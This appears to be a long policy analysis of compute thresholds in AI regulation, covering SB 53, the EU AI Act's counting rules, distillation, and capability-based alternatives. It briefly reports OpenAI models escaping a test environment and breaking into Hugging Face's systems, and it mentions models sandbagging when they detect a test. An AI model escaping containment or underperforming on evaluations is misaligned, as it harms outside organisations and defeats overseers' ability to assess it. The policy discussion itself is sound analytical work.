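Outside estimates had indeed been higher. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3×10^26 operations. His assumptions were 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them, or 78 trillion tokens:

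6 × (650×10^9) × (78×10^12) ≈ 3.0×10^26 FLOP

After the disclosure he lowered the guesses to 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × (450×10^9) × (27×10^12) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

The new figure is a quarter of the old one, and both fit what he knew about the cost of running the models. So an outsider's estimate for a closed model can easily be wrong by a factor of four, which is enough to put the model on the wrong side of a threshold.

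Nesov also stresses that McCandlish said "most". He thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, probably took more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses 3×10^26 for the first Fable 5. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models are still the ones with the most training compute. The disclosure mainly shows that a 10^26 threshold is too high to cover the whole frontier.

Training compute has also fallen far behind the old trend. If the largest runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's roughly 2×10^25 FLOP in March 2023, they would have reached about 1.8×10^27 FLOP by mid-2026. A Claude model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP used less than an eighteenth of that, and even Nesov's figure for Fable 5 is only a sixth of it.

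According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 requires a transparency report for each frontier model a company releases, but not for models trained with less than 10^26 operations. McCandlish's figures support Anthropic's campaign for a lower threshold, so the company has a reason to publicise them. But he says a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

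backslashN sees a problem for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If training a frontier model takes less compute than the agreements' designers assumed, a cluster too small to monitor could train one sooner. Nesov replies that this depends on where the most dangerous capabilities appear. If methods introduced in 2026 tripled efficiency, matching the first Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

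### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily. Neither this incident nor the similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days triggered any duty under SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

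The evidence that the threshold missed a dangerous model in this incident is thin. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on the 10^26 figure for leaving the incident outside the law, but he also said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other developers use. Whether the two OpenAI models had crossed 10^26 is not public, and according to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts had already placed some of OpenAI's models above it in 2025.

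There is better evidence for a different gap, in how SB 53 treats frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to these models and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. Because SB 53 defines frontier models by compute, the amendment would cover a repeat of the incident only if the models involved were trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI presumably thinks the compute threshold was not the obstacle to covering the incident.

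The law also limits which events a company must report. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's position was that the incident did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". That phrase does not necessarily refer to compute. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and it requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. A break-in that hurt nobody might not be reportable even if the model had taken 10^27 FLOP to train.

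State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. SB 1047 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, so its advantage in a case like this would have come from its wider duties.

California's November 2026 recommendations fit this reading. They include independent testing at every stage from training to deployment and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The compute threshold may have contributed, but the law's limits on which stages and events it covers are the more likely cause, and lowering the threshold would not remove them.

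Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable under the Act, and OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office. Reporting serious incidents is one of the Act's systemic-risk duties, which have a compute threshold a tenth of California's. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. One possible gap is the condition that Ord noted, because the Act's duties might not apply to a model that a company never places on the EU market.

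### Models that stay above the threshold after falling behind

The opposite mistake becomes more common as models age, because a model whose training compute passes 10^25 FLOP stays above that threshold even as the frontier advances.

As of June 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. None could have been ahead of that month's frontier. The frontier rose by 14 points a year, so by December 2026 it had gained about 21 points, nearly the distance between GPT-4o and o3. All 33 models were therefore far from the frontier by then, except any that their developers had since improved substantially.

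The number of models above the 10^25 threshold will keep growing. Over 200 models are projected to exceed 10^26 by 2030, so at least as many, and probably many more, would exceed 10^25. Such projections may be too high if they rest on outside estimates of the kind McCandlish disputes. But even a quarter of the projected number would put at least 50 models above 10^25, and most would be well behind the best.

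Whether those models are false alarms depends on what the law is meant to detect. The AI Act judges models against the most advanced ones, and by that standard nearly all of the 33 no longer qualify, although the presumption still applies until a provider successfully contests it. If the law is meant to detect models that can help someone build a weapon, the frontier is irrelevant, because a model that could give such help in June 2025 can still give it.

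## How the rules count compute for distilled, sparse and modified models

Whether a model is above a threshold also depends on what compute its developer has to count. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and a recital gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give the details. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines. No formal alternative to them exists yet. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

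### What the European Commission counts

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a provider counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the threshold of 10^25, the general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Subject | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP | Need not count |
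|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Every update of its parameters | Recalculating intermediate results to save memory |
| Synthetic data | Generating private data, including samples the provider discards | Generating data that is publicly accessible |
| Other models | Training any model whose parameters the provider merges in or starts from | Training a teacher or a reward model |
| Research | | Evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments with synthetic data |

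If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because that text may be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the web.

The row on other models matters most for distillation. A company that makes a small model by pruning a large one and continuing training has to add the large model's entire training compute. If it instead starts from random parameters and trains on text the large model generated, it adds none of that compute, because it reuses none of the large model's parameters. The rule may also let a developer leave out much of its own post-training compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, learned from more than ten specialist models, and the exception for teachers applies even when the teacher is a version of the same model.

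The guidelines allow both of the usual methods for estimating compute but give no formula for mixture-of-experts models. A provider can still multiply the number of passes through the network by the operations in each pass, so only active parameters count. An operation counts the same at any numerical precision.

The estimate may be off by up to 30% of the reported figure, and the provider judges for itself whether it is that accurate. A provider that reports 9.9×10^24 FLOP could therefore have used up to 1.29×10^25 without breaking this rule. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring its use of compute, because its own later updates count as part of the same model and add to the total. Compute used to answer users' requests does not count.

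### The one-third rule

A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Its duties then cover only the modification, according to the European Commission's FAQ. But if the original posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified version does too, and the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

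A company that doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed limit instead. The limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't.

The limit is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute on a larger model. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the limit at present. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model, including the compute for generating the samples, took about 0.07% of the compute Alibaba had used, so DeepSeek would not count as the provider of the resulting R1 student model under this test.

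The rule also leaves a small gap just below the upper threshold. If one company trains a model with 8×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5×10^24, the total of 1.05×10^25 exceeds the threshold. But the first company stayed below it, and the second isn't a provider because it added only 31% of the original compute, which is less than one third. The one-third rule is only indicative, however, and the Commission can designate a model at any level of compute.

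### Fine-tuning and distillation in the state laws

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, and it doesn't list inference after release. Like the EU's rules, it makes no adjustment for numerical precision.

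SB 53 has no equivalent of the one-third rule. The vetoed SB 1047 had a fixed limit. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*).

New York initially went further on distillation. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models distilled from them at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The Act defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". That definition might have excluded a student model that matched its teacher only in chemistry, for example,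 or one that was as large as its teacher.

The clause never took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment Hochul signed in March 2026 removed it, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. New York's definition now follows California's.

### Three invented models

**A sparse model.** It has 1.2 trillion total parameters, 40 billion of them active, and its developer pretrains it on 35 trillion tokens:

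6 × (40×10^9) × (35×10^12) = 8.4×10^24 FLOP

Reinforcement learning takes another 1.0×10^24 FLOP. The pretraining text includes 2 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, which the developer kept from 10 trillion written by an earlier model with 40 billion active parameters. Generating all 10 trillion took 2 × (40×10^9) × (10×10^12) = 8×10^23 FLOP. The EU total is 1.02×10^25, just above the 10^25 threshold. If the compute used to generate the discarded text didn't count, the total would be 9.6×10^24, just below the threshold. California's list doesn't include synthetic data, so its total is 9.4×10^24, far below its threshold of 10^26.

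Suppose a developer pretrains a dense student model with 30 billion parameters, starting from random parameters, on 12 trillion tokens of ordinary text. This takes 2.16×10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 200 billion active parameters, which took 1.5×10^26 FLOP to train, then generates 400 billion tokens (1.6×10^23 FLOP), and the developer fine-tunes the student on the best 100 billion (1.8×10^22 FLOP). Pretraining, generation and fine-tuning add up to an EU total of 2.3×10^24 FLOP. The student is therefore a general-purpose model without a presumption of systemic risk, and California's law doesn't cover it.

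New York's original clause would probably not have covered this student model either. If 10^25 operations cost $30 million, the distillation cost about $500,000, a tenth of the clause's minimum.

Suppose a company fine-tunes another company's open model, which took 9×10^25 FLOP to train, using a further 1.5×10^25 FLOP. That is 17% of the original compute, so the company isn't a provider under the EU's rule, although the modification alone took more than 10^25 FLOP. But if the company could neither know nor estimate the original's compute, its limit would be 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and the same modification would make it a provider with systemic-risk duties.

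In California, the total of 1.05×10^26 makes the result a frontier model. It is less clear whether the company is a "frontier developer", which SB 53 defines as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train the model to meet the frontier-model threshold. The company itself used only a seventh of the total, but the law also counts the compute from the original training run.

| Model | EU total | EU result | California total | California result |
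|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 1.02×10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | 9.4×10^24 | Not covered |
| Student | 2.3×10^24 | General-purpose only | 2.2×10^24 | Not covered |
| Fine-tuned | 1.5×10^25 added to 9×10^25 | Company not a provider | 1.05×10^26 | Frontier model, company's status unclear |

### The Joint Research Centre study

The European Commission drew on outside experts for its guidelines. One of their studies for its Joint Research Centre, *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), recommends counting by default all compute that directly contributes to updating a deployed model's parameters, and excluding compute only on clear criteria. If the rules instead listed what counts, developers could keep compute from being counted by inventing a method that isn't on the list.

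Developers can exploit exclusions too. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates an incentive for designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, so regulators will have to keep revising it. They also admit that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier.

They see better algorithms as a reason to lower the threshold, and society's adaptation to AI and regulators' limited capacity as possible reasons to raise it. They propose using the threshold to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it twice a year. They also want developers to notify regulators when committing the compute, after training, and once the model is final.

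### Pistillo and Villalobos's adjustments

Pistillo and Villalobos look for ways a developer could get a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, and partly about President Biden's order, which has since been revoked, but the adjustments they propose could apply to any compute threshold.

- **Fine-tuning** should count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They found a statistically significant gain in performance, of about 2%, at 14.4%.
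- **Model reuse**, which includes distillation, can save up to about ten times the compute, and the count should allow for that.
- **Model expansion**, which means enlarging a trained model and training it further, saves 20% to 76%.
- **Inference** should count too. Using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount usually saves a factor of about 100 in training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much saves a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

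The fine-tuning limit now looks too high. OpenAI's o1 probably needed less than 10% extra compute for its large gains in reasoning, so a 15% limit would have left that training uncounted. The EU and California avoid this problem by counting a developer's own fine-tuning from the first operation.

A developer can apply the factor of ten for reuse without knowing anything about the teacher, but someone has to decide which compute to multiply. Multiplying the invented student's whole total gives 2.3×10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, while multiplying only the distillation compute gives a total of 3.9×10^24, well below it. The range of possible savings from model expansion is also wide enough to determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A model that took 4×10^24 FLOP would count as 5×10^24 if expansion saved 20% and as 1.7×10^25 if it saved 76%.

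Adjusting for inference is the least workable of the four. Users choose how much inference to run after the model is finished, so a developer can't calculate it in advance. If regulators assumed heavy use and multiplied every total by 100, the threshold of 10^25 would in effect drop to 10^23, where the EU's lightest rules for general-purpose models begin.

### Epoch AI's three objections

Epoch AI doubts that better accounting alone can keep compute a good proxy for capability. It first objects that some kinds of training, such as reasoning training, add much more capability per FLOP than others. A regulator could weight each kind differently, but researchers don't know the right weights. The weights may also depend on one another, since reasoning training could work better with a stronger base model or a better reward model.

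The second objection is that the usual sum of pretraining and post-training compute leaves out some of the compute developers use. Besides teacher models, Epoch AI mentions reward models, for which a company might generate millions of answers. OpenAI's researchers credited such models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Moonshot used models to create practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The EU's broad rule on synthetic data might cover the compute for those environments, but the guidelines explicitly exclude the training of reward models.

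Epoch AI's third objection is that a released model's abilities also depend on its tools and inference budget. Even a complete count of training compute leaves these out.

Better counting therefore helps only with the second objection. Epoch AI thinks regular updates to the threshold might be enough if only pretraining algorithms were improving, but the methods used in training are also changing. It still considers compute useful, alongside capability tests, for choosing which models deserve scrutiny.

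### Adding the teacher's compute

The most obvious way to account for distillation is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's. The hypothetical student's total would then rise from 2.3×10^24 to about 1.5×10^26 FLOP, above both main thresholds. This rule would also give developers less reason to train one very large model privately and release only its students.

But the same rule would cover very weak models. Suppose a university trains a billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using 6×10^21 FLOP, and then fine-tunes it on a few thousand answers from the same teacher. Its total would be 1.5×10^26 FLOP, about the same as the much stronger student's. If the rule also counted AI-written text on the web, nearly every new model would have a frontier teacher, and the total would no longer distinguish between them.

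Teachers can also have some of their training in common, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's did. If ten specialist teachers started from the same pretrained model, adding up their full training compute would count that pretraining ten times. Adding V4-Pro's own 9.7×10^24 FLOP would bring the sum to about 1.1×10^26, above the American threshold, even though DeepSeek pretrained the model only once. A rule could require developers to count shared training once, but they would then need a record of where every teacher came from.

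A student's developer often can't get such a record, because companies such as Anthropic don't publish the figures, and outside estimates can be far off. The Commission's fallback for the one-third rule suggests assuming 10^25 FLOP for any teacher with systemic risk. But then every student of such a teacher, including the university's, would cross the threshold.

New York's original clause used a minimum cost and a test of similar capability to limit how many student models it covered. Because distillation is cheap, the minimum cost would have excluded strong students as well as weak ones. The capability test is closer to what regulators want to know, but a developer can't apply it before training. Requiring developers to disclose which models they used as teachers and how much text they took from those models would be simpler. Regulators could then decide which students to test, and the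 compute total would keep a clear meaning.

### Checking a declared total

A provider's notification to the Commission must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and describe how the provider calculated it. Erben and colleagues recommend requiring two estimates, one from hardware and one from parameters and tokens, so that regulators can compare them. A large mismatch would need an explanation, such as the mismatch between the estimate from DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours and the one from its total parameters.

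Compute figures can also differ even when reported honestly. A training program that recalculates all its intermediate results performs about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the provider may leave out the extra two. The same cluster may also run evaluations, failed experiments and reward-model training, none of which has to be counted. Cloud companies' records can show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not which operations count toward the total.

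Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This would catch a developer that left most of a training run out of its declared total, but it would also flag efficient sparse models and strong distilled models. The Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An evaluation can reveal a suspicious result, but regulators still need the training records to find out whether the declared total was wrong.

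Undeclared training runs are harder to find. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, registering big computing clusters and protecting employees who report violations. Most of these measures would need international cooperation, and the researchers doubt that regulators can check compute comprehensively without new laws or agreements.

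## Ways to set the line: lower, adjustable, by developer or by tested capability

Even with better counting rules, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date and misses capable models trained with little compute. Legislators can also lower the threshold, make it adjustable, or use something other than compute to decide which models need scrutiny.

### A lower fixed threshold

Anthropic (2026) proposed a lower threshold to the US government in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. A developer would have safety duties if it

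- develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and
- either earns more than $500 million a year from AI (adjusted for inflation) or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

These developers would have to test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would also have to publish the results and give an independent evaluator access.

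A lower threshold makes up for better algorithms and sparse designs, which reduce the compute needed for a given capability. President Biden's order introduced the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. If efficiency has tripled every year since, performance that took 10^26 FLOP at that time takes about 3.3×10^24 in December 2026. If efficiency has instead grown by a factor of 1.9 a year, the slower rate from Patel and Han's experiments, it takes 1.4×10^25. Anthropic's threshold lies between these two values, so it roughly restores the original capability level. But this is a one-time correction, and efficiency keeps improving. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, at roughly 3×10^24 FLOP each, are already below the new threshold.

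The framework handles distillation differently, by using its compute test to identify developers. A developer that meets the test must publish a risk report every six months on all the models it offers to outside users, including small students distilled from its own large models, whatever their training compute. For students that other companies make, the framework asks developers to watch for unauthorised distillation and proposes channels for reporting it to the government and to one another.

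In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, as saying that the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, according to *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). The bill's main rival is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. The House discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act matched California's definition, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

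David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected that Anthropic's draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", and repeated the criticism on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that smaller firms would find compliance costs harder to absorb than well-funded ones. The article puts leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

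A threshold of 10^27 FLOP is probably too high for at least one leading company. Four days after Sacks spoke, McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov guesses that the first Fable 5 took 3×10^26. But Sacks is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, since dozens of older models exceed it.

His argument about small firms is weaker because of the framework's size test. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's state and local government relations, told WIRED it was hard to imagine a startup meeting a threshold that includes $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED countered that a handful of promising startups arguably could, now that a competitive frontier model takes billions of dollars in capital. But a startup with that much money can also afford a compliance team. At the $30 million assumed earlier for 10^25 operations,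 a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for 33 such training runs. Small firms are therefore spared mainly by the size test, and Sacks's objection would be strong only against a bill that dropped it. His word "eventually" still has some force, because the revenue threshold rises only with inflation, while AI companies' revenues have grown much faster.

A law with a lower threshold covers more models, but it can still be weaker overall. Safety advocates criticized the draft as too weak for reasons that have little to do with its threshold. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the bill would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic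 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part on state laws.

### A threshold that moves

A threshold could instead change every year. The difficulty is that there are good arguments for moving it in opposite directions. Let T₀ be the original threshold, g the yearly gain in efficiency, r the yearly growth of the largest training runs, and t the number of years. To keep covering the same level of capability, the threshold has to fall:

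T = T₀ / gᵗ

To keep covering the same few models at the top, it has to rise:

T = T₀ × rᵗ

Suppose efficiency triples and the largest training runs grow fourfold each year. Starting from the October 2023 threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the first formula gives a threshold of 3.3×10^24 FLOP after 3.1 years. The second gives 7.4×10^27, about 2,200 times as much.

The right formula depends on the purpose of the law. If legislators worry about models that can help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall. It should rise if they want early warning of abilities no model has had before, or if the regulator has only enough staff to examine 20 models.

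The rising threshold would be far above any known training run, because the largest runs have grown more slowly than the old trend. A regulator could avoid this by setting the threshold at, for example, a tenth of the largest actual run. The number of models above it would then stay fairly stable, but the regulator would have to know the size of the largest run. The threshold would be 10^26 FLOP if that run used 10^27, but 3×10^25 if it used Nesov's figure of 3×10^26. One company could also release its competitors from their duties by training a model with ten times as much compute as anyone else's, without making any of the other models safer.

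A relative threshold also misses dangerous models behind the frontier. California's legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law.

The AI Act mixes the two purposes. It defines the capabilities that create systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, which is a reason to raise the threshold as the frontier advances. But Article 51(3), which allows the European Commission to amend the threshold, mentions both algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can then afford large runs.

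The Commission can make the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, which is faster than amending the Act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, and they can extend that by another three.

California's procedure is slower. Under *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the California Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions every year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature must enact. If the legislature acted in 2027 on the first recommendations, the new definitions would normally take effect in January 2028. With efficiency tripling every year, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP when the recommendations are due would take 3.3×10^25 FLOP by then.

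Earlier California bills would have allowed faster changes. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required a state agency to update the definition of covered models by regulation every year, according to the California Legislature. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a large developer, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed that power to satisfy opponents. In the same round of amendments, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, as the California Assembly (2025) recorded in September.

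The opponents' worry was reasonable, because an agency that can redefine who is covered can greatly expand its own reach. LawAI, a legal research organisation, suggests ways to make updating work, including periodic reviews, a designated body with enough information and expertise, and a clause stating the law's purpose. That clause would be especially useful for a compute threshold, because without it the agency can't tell which of the two formulas to follow. Frequent changes also make planning harder for developers, who reserve chips long in advance. A law could address this by holding each training run to the threshold in force when it begins.

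### Looking at the developer

Another option is to regulate companies by their size or spending. SB 53 does this in part, because most of its requirements apply only to developers that also pass the revenue test, as the Carnegie Endowment explains.

A June 2025 Carnegie Endowment essay proposed going further and making the developer the main trigger. A company might be covered once its yearly spending on AI research, or on compute, reached a set amount. Its duties would concern its procedures and activities more than any one model. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would work this way. It has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

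A spending test avoids many of the accounting problems with distillation and post-training. If one company trains a teacher, generates synthetic data, makes ten specialist models and distills them all into a student, a regulator doesn't need to divide the compute between them. The company paid for all of it, so all of it counts toward the total spending that brings the company under the law. The duties can also begin before any model is finished and cover models used only internally, such as those under internal evaluation in the Hugging Face incident.

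Revenue tests and spending tests cover different companies. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product has no revenue, so SB 53's revenue test doesn't cover it even if it trains one of the largest models in the world. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover it. A revenue test based on the previous calendar year is also slow to cover a fast-growing company.

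The main objection is that a small company can have a very capable model, especially if it uses another company's model as a teacher. The hypothetical student model in the previous section took 2.3×10^24 FLOP, which costs about $7 million at $30 million per 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would meet Michigan's $5 million test for a single model but could easily spend less than $100 million a year overall.

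A test based on company size can also cover too much. A large company may train hundreds of small models that sort mail or transcribe speech, and writing a safety report on each would waste time. Most size tests therefore add a second condition for the models themselves, or set duties that vary with what each model can do.

### Testing what the model can do

Legislators could also base the threshold on capability, which is what they wanted compute to indicate. Such a threshold would work equally well for dense and sparse models, and for distilled models and models trained from scratch. Legislators would not have to change the law if someone found a way to reach the same capability with a hundredth of the compute.

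The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks, along with a process for regular updates. Anthropic's framework also says that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models come to need less compute.

One version would apply duties to models that score above a certain level on a benchmark index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. This would add little work, because developers run most of the benchmarks anyway. But an overall score can be a poor guide to a single skill such as hacking.

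Dangerous-capability evaluations test for such skills directly. In a cybersecurity evaluation, the tester might give a model access to a simulated company network and record how many steps of an attack it completes. In biology, the tester might ask two groups of non-experts to plan a laboratory procedure, one with the model's help and one with only the internet, and compare the results. These evaluations measure something much closer to what legislators care about, but they require specialist staff and sometimes weeks of work.

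The AI Act already lets the European Commission use evidence of this kind for models below 10^25 FLOP. When it considers whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, it must take account of the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or substitutes such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
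- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

Only one of the seven criteria is clearly about tested capability, and the first three measure what went into the model. The criteria have no set weights, so the Commission has to judge each case. The list also doesn't specify whether to count a sparse model's total or active parameters, which differ by a factor of 33 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two criteria about users don't suit open-weight models well, since people can download and run these models without registering with anyone. Still, the list allows the Commission to cover a strong distilled model that falls below the compute threshold.

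One of several problems with capability tests is that some precautions, such as protecting the parameters from theft, have to be ready before there is a finished model to test. Developers can test early versions during training or extrapolate from smaller models, but they may miss skills that improve suddenly.

Results also depend on how hard the tester tries. If a model completes an attack in 2% of attempts, a tester who makes only five attempts will probably never see it succeed. Tools, better instructions and further training can bring out abilities that a quick test misses. For instance, a test of GPT-4o would have badly underestimated o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. A test that finds no dangerous ability therefore gives only a lower limit on what the model can do. For open-weight models, testers should fine-tune the model first, since anyone who downloads it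 can do the same.

Chance also affects which models near the threshold are covered. If a law applied to models that solve at least half of a set of 100 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 45% would have about an 18% chance of meeting the threshold.

Developers can also game the tests. They usually want high scores, but have a reason to want low ones if high scores bring legal duties. A developer could submit a version with little post-training and restore the missing skills after the test, or train the model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying ability. Some models may also underperform when they detect a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Secret test questions, access to versions without safety training and repeated tests after release help, though each makes testing more expensive.

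### Compute as a filter, evaluation as the decision

Many proposals, including Heim and Koessler's, use compute, which is easy to measure, to decide which models undergo more demanding capability tests. The results of those tests then determine which duties apply. LawAI calls compute thresholds "an excellent initial filter" and capability evaluations a particularly promising complement.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, took a similar position. Its final version said that training compute alone was not the best way to decide which models to regulate, partly because AI's training needs keep changing, as *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again* reports. It accepted compute as an inexpensive first screen, to be used with risk evaluations and evidence of a model's effects after release. SB 53 adopted the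 report's general philosophy of "trust but verify" but not this part of its advice on scope, because no evaluation can bring a model under the law or exempt it.

A filter reduces the number of models regulators evaluate, but its main limitation is that they never evaluate the dangerous models it misses. Suppose 200 models appear in a year and ten are dangerous. A compute threshold selects eight of the dangerous models and 60 of the other 190, so regulators evaluate 68 models instead of 200. If the evaluation correctly flags 90% of the dangerous models tested and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, regulators find about seven dangerous models and wrongly flag three. A better evaluation could find at most eight of the ten.

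The compute threshold in a layered design should therefore be lower than one that triggers heavy duties directly. This is acceptable because a false alarm leads only to an evaluation. Regulators also need a way to require evaluations of models below the threshold, for instance after an incident or an unexpectedly strong benchmark result. The AI Act comes close to this arrangement, since providers can contest its presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. But the duties start with the presumption, so the provider of a weak model must comply until the Commission accepts its arguments.

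Layered designs also depend on good evaluators. If developers choose and pay them, evaluators may compete by being undemanding. Charlie Bullock of LawAI made this criticism of Anthropic's draft bill, which would let evaluators certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act would instead set standards for them. Anthropic had warned of this problem in its framework, and suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers.

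The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) is a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53. Under that approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check their claims. The guide says California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. It also lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

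California's recommendations, which the Governor announced eight days later, would give companies less freedom. Besides requiring independent testing at every stage, the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies". It could order a company to shut down a dangerous model immediately, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. California has also just passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

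If the state applied its standards to every AI company, basic duties would no longer depend on compute, and a small company with a strong distilled model would have them too. The state would also have to decide how much testing to require of a university or a ten-person startup, and it could still use a compute threshold for that.

### Two models under each design

The designs are easiest to compare on two invented models that are hard for a compute threshold to classify:

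- The student from the previous section has 30 billion parameters and took 2.3×10^24 FLOP. Suppose it scores 150 on a capability index and can carry out most of a simulated network attack. Its developer earns $40 million a year and spends $80 million.
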